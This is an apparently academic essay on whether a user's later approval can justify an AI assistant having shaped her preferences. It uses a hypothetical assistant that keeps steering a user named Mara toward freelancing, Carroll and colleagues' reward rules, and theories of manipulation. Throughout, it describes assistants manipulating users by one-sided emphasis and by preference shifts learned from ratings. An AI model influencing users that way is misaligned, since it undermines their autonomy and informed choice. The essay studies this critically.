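Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad one did something is usually a good reason to believe one should do it. In the case of the paper, she would be glad she had worked because working really was the better option. But she says the reasoning can fail when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from love, attachment, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Several of these could apply to Mara. If the assistant understated the cost of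 a private pension, her gladness may rest on misleading evidence. Even if it told her everything, she may have grown fond of her clients and be unable to imagine herself still at the insurance company. Those attitudes are sensible now, but they are little evidence of whether the assistant advised her well in March.

Howard, by contrast, thinks that even in the case of the paper, gladness proves nothing until we compare it with how the person would have felt about the alternative. On her test, an action gains support if the person would reasonably be glad it happened and would reasonably have regretted it if it hadn't happened. Mara's approval would count for much more if she would have regretted staying. If she would have been content either way, Howard's test doesn't settle the question, and we have to compare the options on other grounds.

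A developer could apply the test to groups by asking everyone in the made-up trial about regret as well as approval. Howard also suggests relying on testimony from people who have lived through the options. Here, those people would include copywriters who thought about leaving and stayed.

### Reasons people give for choices they never made

Howard thinks that approval can have worth even if an influence caused it. All values have some causal history. Children whose parents make them take piano lessons, for example, may come to value music because of the lessons. Howard's test is whether the person can now support the value with her own reasons. Mara might give reasons other than "the assistant told me to", such as that she sleeps better, turns down dull work and no longer has anyone rewriting her copy.

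Experiments on choice blindness make such reasons harder to rely on. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

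Hall, Johansson and a colleague did something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They secretly reversed two statements on a questionnaire that people had just filled in. Of 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many then argued for the opposite of their original answers.

A 2014 study by the same researchers let people choose again between the same pairs of faces. Participants were more likely to pick a face they had first rejected if the trick had led them to believe they had chosen it. So a false belief about a past choice changed what people later preferred, and they could also give reasons for it.

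Choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less than leaving a job, and a person who has wanted something for years would probably notice if somebody told her she wanted the opposite. An assistant also wouldn't normally deceive a user about her own choices, but one with memory could mislead her by accident. Suppose it records a polite reply from Mara as "User wants to freelance" and says in May, "Since you've decided to go freelance, let's look at your savings." It has attributed to her a decision she didn't make. She may correct it. If she doesn't, the experiments suggest she could explain the decision convincingly and come to want it more.

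The results do not show that Mara's reasons are false. She may well sleep better, for example. But her ability to give good reasons for a preference doesn't show how she came to have it, so a developer can't use it to tell whether she reached the preference through her own thinking or picked it up through repetition.

### Is the timing at fault?

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that the timing of consent doesn't affect whether it can justify an action. He tries to show that each objection to consent given afterwards applies equally to consent given beforehand, which everyone accepts can make an action permissible. If he is right, the objection to relying on a user's later approval can't simply be that it comes after the influence.

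The objection that nostalgia makes people consent too easily to past interference also applies to prior consent, because people think wishfully about the future. Van De Veer objected that a person might be struck by a car before she has a chance to consent, which would make the morality of the interference depend on luck. Chwang answers that luck can also undermine prior consent, for instance if somebody tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed to an operation she refused. If we judge by the facts, both the surgeon and the person who interfered acted without consent, but neither is at fault if we judge by what they could reasonably expect. The objection works only if we judge prior consent by one standard and later consent by the other.

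Chwang answers the laundering objection in the same way. If a mad scientist does something to passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting, their consent doesn't make it permissible. Consent he brainwashed them into giving beforehand would be worthless too, yet nobody concludes from this that prior consent never counts. The consent is worthless in both cases because brainwashing bypasses a person's reason. When somebody pulls a man back from an unsafe bridge, whether he minds afterwards still depends on his own thinking, so his later consent can count.

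Suppose that in June, after three months of hints about freelancing, the assistant asks Mara whether she would like regular career suggestions, and she says yes. She has consented in advance to its later suggestions, but the earlier hints may have produced that consent, just as they may have produced her approval a year later. A developer therefore can't avoid laundering simply by asking permission first.

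Chwang then has to say what separates brainwashing from acceptable influence. He first treats brainwashing as a case of someone changing her mind, where the opinion she held before the brainwashing surely counts for more. This raises a puzzle from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff (1994), who asked what to do about someone who is grateful for an intervention, later regrets it, and may change her mind again. Chwang replies that people also waver before an intervention, so defenders of prior consent need an answer too. (Richard Pettigrew's proposal to give some weight to both earlier and later selves is one candidate.)

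But Chwang admits that this doesn't cover people who had no earlier view. Neither a child raised in a cult nor a child with an ordinary upbringing had an earlier opinion to override. For these cases, he says that some causal routes to consent are legitimate and others are not, and that theorists of consent still have to work out which.

His reply succeeds against anyone who dismisses Mara's approval merely because it came afterwards. It helps less with deciding whether her approval counts. If she had no view about freelancing in February, hers is one of the cases he leaves open. The assistant didn't bypass her reason, since she read what it wrote and thought about it. But a user can also reason about what she reads when an assistant brings up freelancing forty times and the value of a pension twice, even though the considerations it gives her are lopsided. Chwang's one clear example of a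 bad route doesn't settle whether such lopsided emphasis is another.

Chwang's comparison also understates a difference between prior and later consent. An action can't normally cause consent given before it, so prior consent goes wrong only if something else has interfered. Later approval always comes after the influence it is supposed to excuse, so the influence could always have produced it. Chwang could answer, as he does about nostalgia, that if later consent fails more often, we should use it more carefully and not rule it out. That seems right, but an assistant that Mara consults several times a week has many opportunities to affect her opinion of it before anyone asks for her approval.

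### What is Mara approving of?

"I'm glad you kept on at me" could mean that Mara likes how things turned out, that she approves of what the assistant did, or that she doesn't hold it against the assistant, and each meaning has different consequences.

A person can like an outcome and still condemn what led to it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child can be happy about the money and still think that the parent had no right to risk it. Chwang recounts an example from Van De Veer in which a gang knocks you out, making you miss a flight on a plane that later explodes. You would be very glad to have missed the flight, but you could still demand compensation from the gang. Similarly, Mara can love freelancing and still think that the assistant should have answered her question about pensions without mentioning freelancing.

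Users can approve of the influence only if they know about it. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) reports that Paul and Sunstein argued in a 2019 paper that a nudge is acceptable if people assent to it afterwards. For example, diners might learn that a cafeteria rearranged its food to encourage healthy eating and agree that this was in their interest. Mara would have to be told how often the assistant raised freelancing without being asked, what it left out, and whether its developer had trained it on her ratings. If she still approved, her approval would count for considerably more than a cheerful message about her clients.

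Disclosure gives a person more information for judging the influence, but it doesn't undo the influence's effect on her. It didn't reverse the shift in attitudes in the autocomplete experiments, and most people who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after the disclosure. They may have liked the book, not cared enough to change it, or acquired a preference that the disclosure didn't remove.

Fabian and Dold also worry that people may approve of a nudge that corrected nothing. They discuss a proposal to give diners smaller plates, on the theory that large plates create a visual illusion that makes people take too much. Its proponents pointed out that customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so smaller plates may add a bias instead of removing one. We can't tell which happened from the customers' satisfaction.

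If Mara means only that she doesn't hold the influence against the assistant, she may be consenting to it in Chwang's sense. On his account, to consent to something is not to mind it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. She could do this and still wish the influence had never happened. Chwang isn't sure whether this is the same as forgiveness.

Critics think later consent can only be forgiveness or approval. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, draws on Kasachkoff and others to argue that the purpose of consent is to permit something that would otherwise violate a person's rights. Those rights would protect her very little if other people could act first and wait to see whether she approved. In Kasachkoff's example, an owner's later approval doesn't turn a theft into borrowing. Chwang replies that later events can affect what was permissible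 earlier, just as a bank may lend someone money today because she will pay it back. But the bank agrees to the loan at the time, whereas nobody asked Mara in March whether the assistant could spend the summer steering her career.

If the critics are right, Mara's message settles only whether she has a complaint. It doesn't permit the assistant to treat the next user the same way. Not every influence needs her approval, either. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that the interference at the unsafe bridge isn't wrong even if the man condemns it afterwards. Similarly, the assistant would have been right to correct a mistaken belief Mara held about freelance pay, even if she resented it.

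*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) distinguishes two concerns behind autonomy, which helps explain what the user's later approval can and can't do. Non-alienation roughly means that a person's life fits her own deep commitments, and sovereignty means that she has the final say. The paper is about hypothetical consent, which a person would have given but didn't, as when doctors give blood to an unconscious patient. Enoch argues that this kind of consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty.

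Later approval seems to work similarly. If Mara still approves after learning everything the assistant did, and would have regretted staying, that is fairly good evidence that her new life isn't alien to her. But her approval can't give her a say in what the assistant kept bringing up between March and October.

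## Should the earlier or the later self decide?

Carroll and colleagues begin with a woman called Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that rule and help her order fast food. The assistant can't defer to both the Alice who made the rule and the Alice who wants to drop it. The conflict is worse if the assistant has learned that it gets better ratings for soothing her worries about her health than for encouraging her to eat well. Alice is then sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the rule.

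Mara has changed her mind in a similar way. In March she was asking about a raise, and in October she wants to resign. Her later approval can't show which of these wishes the assistant should have served, so a developer might give the assistant a fixed rule for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules.

The rules use their changing-reward model, in which a person's cognitive state θ determines how she scores each step. The score she would give step t in state θ is rₜ(θ), and Σ denotes the total over all steps. When the outcome is uncertain, the assistant maximises the average total. Most of the rules differ only in which θ they use to score the steps. If every self she could become agreed on the best policy, the choice of rule would probably not matter.

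### Serving the earlier self

The assistant could go on serving the person as she was at the start:

Σ rₜ(θ₀)

Letting the earlier self decide looks safe, because an assistant scored only on the user's original preferences seems to gain nothing by changing them. It also resembles a common way of building AI systems, in which developers learn what someone wants and then train the system on that fixed record.

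Deferring to the earlier self can lock in harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot serving Charlie, who at the start approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he was about to question them. The rule can also lead the assistant to undo a good change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the assistant, and later stops believing the theories by chance, the best policy under this rule is to make him a conspiracy theorist again.

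Lock-in can also happen gradually, with an assistant that keeps learning. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model users whose circumstances change and whose values have to keep up. As in the toy model of memory, the assistant's picture of the user and her actual values move towards each other, here by fractions λ and α of the gap at each step. Her values also move a fraction w of the way towards those that would suit her circumstances. Suppose that the best values shift by a steady amount v per step. Leaving out friends and random changes, the equations imply that she ends up lagging behind by

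(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant, α is 0 and the lag is v / w. If α and the assistant's learning rate λ are both 0.1, the lag doubles. If α is 0.1 and λ is only 0.02, the lag is six times as long as it would be without the assistant. If the assistant never learns, the lag keeps growing. The user may not notice, because in the model she uses the assistant more when its picture of her values is accurate, whether or not those values still suit her life. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

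The paper concludes that assistants should adapt as people change. Its model assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values. This simplification is useful but, as the paper acknowledges, a poor guide to ethics. Under it, someone who refuses to adapt to a bad society would count as lagging.

### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues illustrate a stranger problem with the earlier-self rule, using a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his assistant could motivate him. If he does become a poet, he will dislike the life.

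If an assistant's rule is to serve the earlier Derek, it should push him into poetry and keep him there, because the earlier Derek would score every step of that life highly. But becoming a poet makes him dislike being one, and the later Derek scores each step at −10, for a total of −1,000 after 100 steps. The rule would require the same thing if he scored each step at −10,000, so there is no limit to how unhappy it could make him.

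The rule was supposed to remove any reason to change people. In Derek's case it requires the assistant to change him, and to leave him miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. Someone could reply that the assistant gave Derek what he wanted, because he always cared more about poetry than happiness, but that would be more convincing if the later Derek still thought the poems were worth it.

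### Serving the later self, or each self in turn

The opposite rule scores everything from the point of view of the person at the end:

Σ rₜ(θ_H)

Letting the later self decide is appealing because people generally understand their lives better in hindsight. But this rule ignores the earlier self completely, so the assistant can do anything to a user that she will end up liking. It makes converting Bob raise the total score even if there is only one step, whereas real-time reward requires at least three, because the converted Bob does all the scoring.

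In Derek's case, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. He becomes ambitious again just in time to judge the whole period, and he is delighted to have been a poet. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human ratings, where an annotator scores a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have persuaded her.

A compromise is to let each self judge her own moment, which is real-time reward:

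Σ rₜ(θₜ)

This seems fair, since each self lives through the moment it scores. But the rule rewards influence over long horizons, as Bob's case showed, and it can even favor influence that neither self wants. Suppose a person normally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once changed, he scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving him alone earns 50. Changing him at once, keeping him changed and leaving him alone only at the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, so under this rule the assistant should influence him. This happens because the rule counts the changed self's 20 as four times the original self's 5, and we may have no good reason to think the two selves use the same scale.

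The short-sighted version also uses the current self, but the assistant maximises rₜ(θₜ) one step at a time and ignores later steps. This still leaves room for clickbait and flattery, as any short horizon does, and it makes the assistant less useful for tasks that need planning.

Developers may find it hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender that picks one video at a time, based on how long it predicts the user will watch over the whole session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are good enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. A chat assistant that chose each reply based on how likely the user was to renew her subscription could likewise end up planning for renewal.

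### Serving the self who would have developed anyway

People change without assistants, so a rule could use the selves that a person would have had under the do-nothing policy π_noop. At each step, it weights every possible self by how likely she would have been:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × rₜ(θ)

This rule avoids holding people to the preferences they started with, and it leaves the original Bob alone. But without an assistant, Derek would stay an ambitious man who never writes, and that man would want the assistant to push him into poetry. Following the rule also means giving up on helping people change in ways they wouldn't manage alone. If a therapy chatbot's client would have stayed anxious without it, good therapy is whatever he would consider good while still anxious.

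A stricter version keeps real-time reward but forbids influence altogether. The assistant maximises Σ rₜ(θₜ) subject to

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

so that its policy π leaves the probable course of the person's preferences exactly as it would have been. This does rule out pushing Derek into poetry and converting Bob. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. A tutor couldn't give a pupil a taste for algebra. An assistant could hardly discuss Mara's career at all, since telling her what freelancers earn might change what she wants.

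### Choosing the correct self

A developer who is confident that one self has the right values could call her θ* and use only her scores:

Σ rₜ(θ*)

This is acceptable if the choice is right. One candidate is the self a person would be under ideal conditions. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. But nobody can ask such a self what it wants. To satisfy the chosen self, the assistant may also have to make the real person less like that self, as it would if somebody chose the ambitious Derek.

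Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows why a formula can't make the choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise, but tired Diana doesn't want it to. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired and would object. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, where the influence also creates a self who approves of it. Yet many people would side with the energetic Diana and with the original Bob. Any rule that looks only at the scores has to treat the two cases alike. (Some people would side with tired Diana too, since a trainer that ignores her objections is being paternalistic.)

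The cases seem to differ in how and why the person changes, which the scores don't measure. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift over time. It argues that an AI should follow a "legitimate" change, for example when the later judgement is better formed, but perhaps ignore an "illegitimate" one. On this view, a developer has to know the cause of a change before deciding which self's preference to use.

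### Making only changes that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of their own, which avoids choosing among the selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self that the person could become thinks it is at least as good as doing nothing:

E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π] ≥ E[Σ rₜ(θ) | π_noop] for every θ

Here E means the average over what might happen. Among the policies that pass, the assistant picks one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. This rule is called ParetoUD, after "unambiguous desirability" and Pareto efficiency in economics.

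The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided would be the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, although the choice will shape much of Taylor's life.

In most cases, at least one possible self objects. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy content and tired Diana objects to the nudges, so the assistant has to leave both of them alone. The rule also gives a veto to every self that some policy could produce, however odd. If an assistant could turn Mara into a person who hates all career advice, that person could veto help with her CV. The more persuasive an assistant is, the more possible selves have a veto. This might be a sensible precaution, but it would make a capable assistant close to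 useless.

### Weighing the selves against each other

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives each self a share of the decision instead of a veto. His paper *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) asks when a government may nudge people into choices that will change their values. He rejects the "as judged by themselves" test because only the later self judges. He also gives a counterexample to changing the test to require approval both before and after the nudge.

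In Pettigrew's case of the unhappy parent, someone without children slightly prefers adopting a child to staying child-free. If she adopts, she will value her whole life much less, though she will still prefer it to the same life without the child. She approves of the nudge toward adopting both beforehand and afterwards. He still thinks she would do better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

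His happy parent starts out preferring to stay child-free, but would love being a parent. He gives the two cases these values:

| | Staying child-free | Being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either of them stays child-free, her values remain as they were before. Pettigrew argues that a person makes decisions on behalf of all her selves, past, present and future. She should therefore give each self a weight, multiply it by the value which that self puts on the outcome, and add up the results. Suppose she gives three quarters of the weight to her present self and one quarter to her future self. For the happy parent, adopting scores

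¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

against 12 for staying child-free. For the unhappy parent it scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

against 120. A nudge is legitimate on his test if it comes out ahead both before and after it happens. After adopting, the parent's present self is the later one, so she would probably swap the weights. The happy parent then gets 98 against 12, and the unhappy parent gets 41 against 120. The government may nudge the happy parent but not the unhappy one.

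People have some freedom in setting the weights. Pettigrew thinks they owe every self at least a little weight unless they find that self's values morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might when looking back on the years when she valued eating meat. They may owe more to a self who made sacrifices for them, or to one the decision will especially affect. Beyond that, they can give less weight to selves they don't recognise themselves in.

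The test has a serious weakness if we apply it to assistants. Let w be the weight on the happy parent's later self. Adopting comes out ahead if

(1 − w) × 8 + w × 128 > 12

which is true whenever w is more than 1/30. She could care about her present self nearly thirty times as much as her future self, and the nudge would still pass. If the later self valued parenthood at 1,208 instead of 128, a weight of just over 1/300 would be enough.

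This may be acceptable for parents, because their love for their children isn't usually the result of anyone's plan. But an assistant can affect how strongly a user later wants something. If it makes that want intense enough, its influence will count as acceptable at almost any weight above zero for the later self. Pettigrew would let Mara give no weight to a self with abhorrent values, but that exception doesn't apply here, because being enthusiastic about freelancing isn't abhorrent.

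We could try to fix this by putting every self on the same scale, so that a strong preference counts no more than a mild one. The happy parent's later self would then need more than half the weight to outweigh the earlier one. But the unhappy parent prefers to have the child both before and after adopting, so nudging her would now pass. Hers is the case the weights were supposed to handle.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew has made progress but raise other doubts. If people set the weights afresh at each decision, they may make plans that they later abandon. A self's scores and weights also might not be separate. When the original Bob scores the conspiracy content at −100, he may already have taken into account that he would be happy with it later. Giving weight to the later Bob's scores as well would then count his happiness twice.

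Many users will never have thought about such weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that they would choose weights that favour it, both before and after being nudged. He doesn't think autonomy explains this restriction, because a person may endorse her new ends even after reflecting on how she got them. He objects to letting an actor with great power over people's lives shape what they live for. He has governments in mind, but a company whose assistant advises many millions of people about their jobs and relationships plausibly has such power too.

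### Preferences about how to change

People often have views about how they want to change. Mara might have said in February that she wished she were braver about work and wanted somebody to push her, or that she tends to get carried away and wants to hear the case for staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who practises an art form to appreciate it better, which makes sense only if she wants to acquire a taste she doesn't yet have.

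The eight rules can account for these preferences only indirectly, through the scores a self gives to the assistant's actions. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a limitation and suggest letting a self score the change from one set of preferences to another. That might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, while Diana, on an ordinary day, may well want to become someone who exercises.

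But her preferences about changing can also change. Alice's first request expressed such a preference, and she later withdrew it. If tired Diana and energetic Diana disagree about whether Diana should become fitter, the assistant again has to choose between them. The assistant can also influence these preferences, just as its hints could have led Mara to consent in June to career suggestions.

A preference about change is therefore better evidence if the user stated it before the assistant had much chance to influence her, so a statement made in February would count for more than the same statement made in June. It still shouldn't bind her forever, as the rule Alice made in February nearly did.

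### What the rules imply for Mara

Suppose that Mara would score a year in each life as follows. The numbers are made up.

| | Staying in the job | Freelancing |
|---|---|---|
| Mara in March | 6 | 4 |
| Mara in October, after the assistant's suggestions | 2 | 9 |
| Mara in October, had the assistant never suggested it | 6 | 5 |

Suppose also that she will go freelance if the assistant keeps suggesting it, and will otherwise stay. The assistant has to decide in spring whether to keep making the suggestion, and in October whether to draft the letter.

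| Whose scores count | Keep suggesting freelancing? | Draft the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | No | No |
| The final self | Yes | Yes |
| Each self in her own moment | Yes, if enough later years count | Yes |
| The current self, one step at a time | Only if she would like that reply | Yes |
| The self who would have developed anyway | No | No |
| Each self, with no influence allowed | No | The assistant has already broken the rule |
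| A chosen "correct" self | Depends who it is | Depends who it is |
| Every possible self | No | No |
| All selves, ¾ on the present one | No (5.25 against 6) | Yes (7.75 against 3) |

Many people would probably say that the assistant should have stopped pushing freelancing in spring, but should help now that Mara has asked. Pettigrew's weights give both answers. Of the eight rules, only the two that use the current self's scores can give both. Real-time reward does if only the first year counts, because the March Mara scores freelancing at 4 against 6. The short-sighted rule would if Mara had disliked the suggestions at the time, but she said that freelancing sounded lovely.

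Most of the rules that protect Mara from being steered in spring also require the assistant to refuse, in October, to help her with a letter she could write herself. It would be siding with the Mara of seven months ago against the one who is asking. Most of the rules that clearly favour helping her in October also allow the steering.

Pettigrew's answer for the spring is fragile, because changing Mara's preferences more would have reversed it. If the suggestions had made her enthusiastic enough to score freelancing at 13 instead of 9, steering her would have come to 6.25 against 6, and the assistant would not have been in the wrong.

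The table also depends on the assistant using March as its starting point. If its developer installs a new version in October and learns everyone's preferences again, the Mara who wants to resign becomes the earlier self, and deferring to the earlier self means drafting the letter. Each time preferences are relearned, the new version starts from whatever the old one produced, even though relearning is the obvious remedy for lock-in. In a related example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob will ask to stay a conspiracy theorist if somebody checks his preferences after he has become one.

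### From preferences to the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that an assistant should add up the preferences of a person's different selves. Doing so requires weights that are very hard to justify, and it treats her as a series of separate moments although she has a single life to run. They propose that developers align an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which it can meet only if it understands the user's preferences.

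We judge human helpers this way. A careers adviser whose client is changing her mind needs to know what good advisers do, not a formula for weighing the client's past and future selves. Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight rules, but even they point out that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest some standards. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, and is careful about carrying a preference over from one context to another. So a note that Mara "values independence", based on complaints about her manager, would be a weak reason to bring up freelancing when she asks about her pension. A good assistant also recognises that some options are too different to rank. It helps the person to make an informed choice and stays neutral about which option is best. And it respects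 her values, which can matter more than her immediate request, while leaving them free to change. (They add that it should respect other people's interests, for example by refusing to help a user harm someone.)

Developers could probably train assistants this way. The annotators who compare replies mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would want for their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such training already aligns models with standards for a role, although developers describe it as alignment with human preferences.

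An advantage of this approach in Mara's case is that it applies in spring, when the assistant is deciding what to mention. If the assistant had stayed neutral between a raise and freelancing, it would have influenced her much less, and nobody would need to choose between her March and October selves because of that influence. In October, respect for her autonomy seems to favour helping with the letter, perhaps after giving her any information the assistant had left out.

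The standards are less precise than a formula, and people will disagree about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide on them collectively. They say a good assistant lets values change in "normatively acceptable" ways and doesn't manipulate them, but this leaves open which ways are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran propose that alignment should govern how AI systems influence the preferences people form, instead of matching the preferences they already have, and this proposal has the same difficulty. A developer who accepts either proposal still has to decide whether lopsided advice like Mara's counts as manipulation.

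## Which ways of shaping a preference leave it worth deferring to?

Suppose Mara likes a steady salary because her father, a builder who was often out of work, told her throughout her childhood to find a job with a pension. If a preference doesn't merit deference when somebody else produced it, then neither her old preference for security nor her new one for independence merits it, and the assistant has nothing left to defer to.

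Hayek gave Galbraith much the same reply. Teachers, friends and therapists even deliberately change what people want, and we don't respect a concertgoer's love of music less because she got it from a teacher.

So outside influence alone can't discredit a preference. Anyone still worried about Mara has to identify a problem with how the assistant influenced her. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by Nora Ammann, argues that some changes to people's values are legitimate and others are not. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process that produced the change, regardless of whether the new value is good. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, and he listens for weeks until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members.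 Both end up with the same harmless taste, so any difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it.

A third character, Finley, had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system filled his feed with it. Ammann thinks Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Mara's case is like Finley's, and to judge it we need more specific criteria for legitimate influence than a comparison with a cult can provide.

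### Reasons, and who selects them

One possible test is whether the influence gave the person reasons to think about or bypassed her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses accounts on which manipulation bypasses reason. Hypnosis and subliminal advertising would be clear examples if they worked as well as people imagine. But this test would rule out very little, because guilt trips and exaggeration don't bypass a person's reason completely, and neither does anything an assistant would normally type.

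One-sided but true arguments pass this test easily. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent plane crashes, all of which happened. Suppose there are ten good points in favour of freelancing and ten equally good points against it, and the assistant tells Mara eight of the points in favour and two of those against. If she takes these as a fair sample, she will conclude that the case for freelancing is four times as strong as the case against. She has made no mistake in her reasoning, and weighing the points more carefully would make the selection influence her more reliably.

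The test can also rule out influence that seems fine. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does, yet Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that such pictures don't seem unambiguously manipulative. A friend's obvious happiness as a freelancer might likewise sway Mara without giving her new information.

### Hidden influence and disclosure

Another possible test is whether the influence was open. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her, and they think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows about the influence, they consider it persuasion when she meaningfully assents and coercion when she doesn't.

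Nagging and guilt trips are awkward for this view, as the encyclopedia points out, because people call them manipulation even though their targets can hardly fail to notice them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) therefore treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. Mara could read every suggestion about freelancing, but she probably couldn't see how often they came or whether training had favoured them.

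A stricter test is whether the want would survive if she learned everything about the influence. But people often disregard such disclosures, as did most of the readers who had kept a sponsored book. If seven months of repetition have made Mara's want strong, it may survive disclosure for that reason. Or she might be so annoyed to learn that the developer had trained the assistant on her ratings that she stays in a job she would be better off leaving.

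We learn most from the test when someone stops wanting something for a relevant reason. If Mara finds out that the assistant hardly mentioned sick pay, looks into it and no longer wants to leave, her want probably depended on the omission. We learn less if she still wants to leave.

### Alternatives, and room to change course

Competition, which gave consumers alternatives, reassured Hayek about advertising. An assistant could also give users alternatives by setting out their other options. But when Mara asked about a raise, her assistant kept bringing up freelancing.

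However, an assistant can list four options and describe three of them in so little detail that only the fourth could appeal to anyone. It can also leave an option out. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power by hiding results from people who depend on it.

Good influence often includes no alternatives. A piano teacher doesn't spend equal time on the violin, and a friend who urges a woman to leave a violent partner needn't argue for staying. But the piano pupil has already chosen the piano. Mara had asked for advice about a choice, so she had more reason to expect to hear about the other options.

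Ammann's own proposal combines two further ideas: how far the person directs the change herself, and whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped listening to jazz at any time, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to stop the change in her preferences. Finley could close the app, but recommender systems can encourage compulsive use.

Mara could have told the assistant to drop the subject, but people do that only when something prompts them to, and a remark about self-employment at the end of an answer about pensions is a weak prompt. Being able to change one's mind also doesn't make the original influence acceptable. Someone who joins a gym because of a false advertisement can lose interest within a week, but the advertisement still misled them. And some legitimate changes, such as coming to love one's child, are hard to reverse.

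### Who benefits

Galbraith objected to producers who create the wants they satisfy. His objection suggests looking at whose interest the influence served, because a company that profits from satisfying a want has a motive to cultivate it.

Motive alone doesn't determine whether an influence is acceptable. Booksellers profit from giving people a taste for novels and therapists charge for their time, but that isn't enough to condemn their influence. Making organ donation the default is well-intentioned and greatly increases registrations, which is good for patients, but it works through inertia and the effort of opting out. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that one could object even to this kind of influence because it overrides people's deliberation.

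They make a similar point about training incentives. A system may have an incentive to influence people and never act on it, while an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. They therefore also consider intent. Without claiming that systems have minds, they say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure intent.

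In Mara's case, the developer wants her to keep subscribing and has no obvious stake in whether she has an employer, so its interest is little evidence of whether freelancing suits her. Knowing that interest may still help show where to look for a bias, for example if people planning to leave their jobs talk to the assistant more.

The philosophy paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that counterexamples have seriously undermined accounts of manipulation based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy or bypassed rationality. But a mark that fails as a definition can still be good evidence of manipulation, and each mark catches some cases that others miss. Checking for serious alternatives catches a true but one-sided argument, which the test of reasoning misses. The test of reasoning would catch an adviser who lists four options fairly and then hypnotises the client into choosing one, which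 a check for alternatives would miss.

### The criteria in *Constructive Alignment*

Kanwal and Tran turn ideas like these into limits on an AI system. In their framework, the system tries to improve a person's well-being, but may do so only in ways that meet five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** her short-term wants, goals, identity and values should not end up in lasting conflict.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back at the end, she should not be dissatisfied with how things went.
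- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors that feed into her preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

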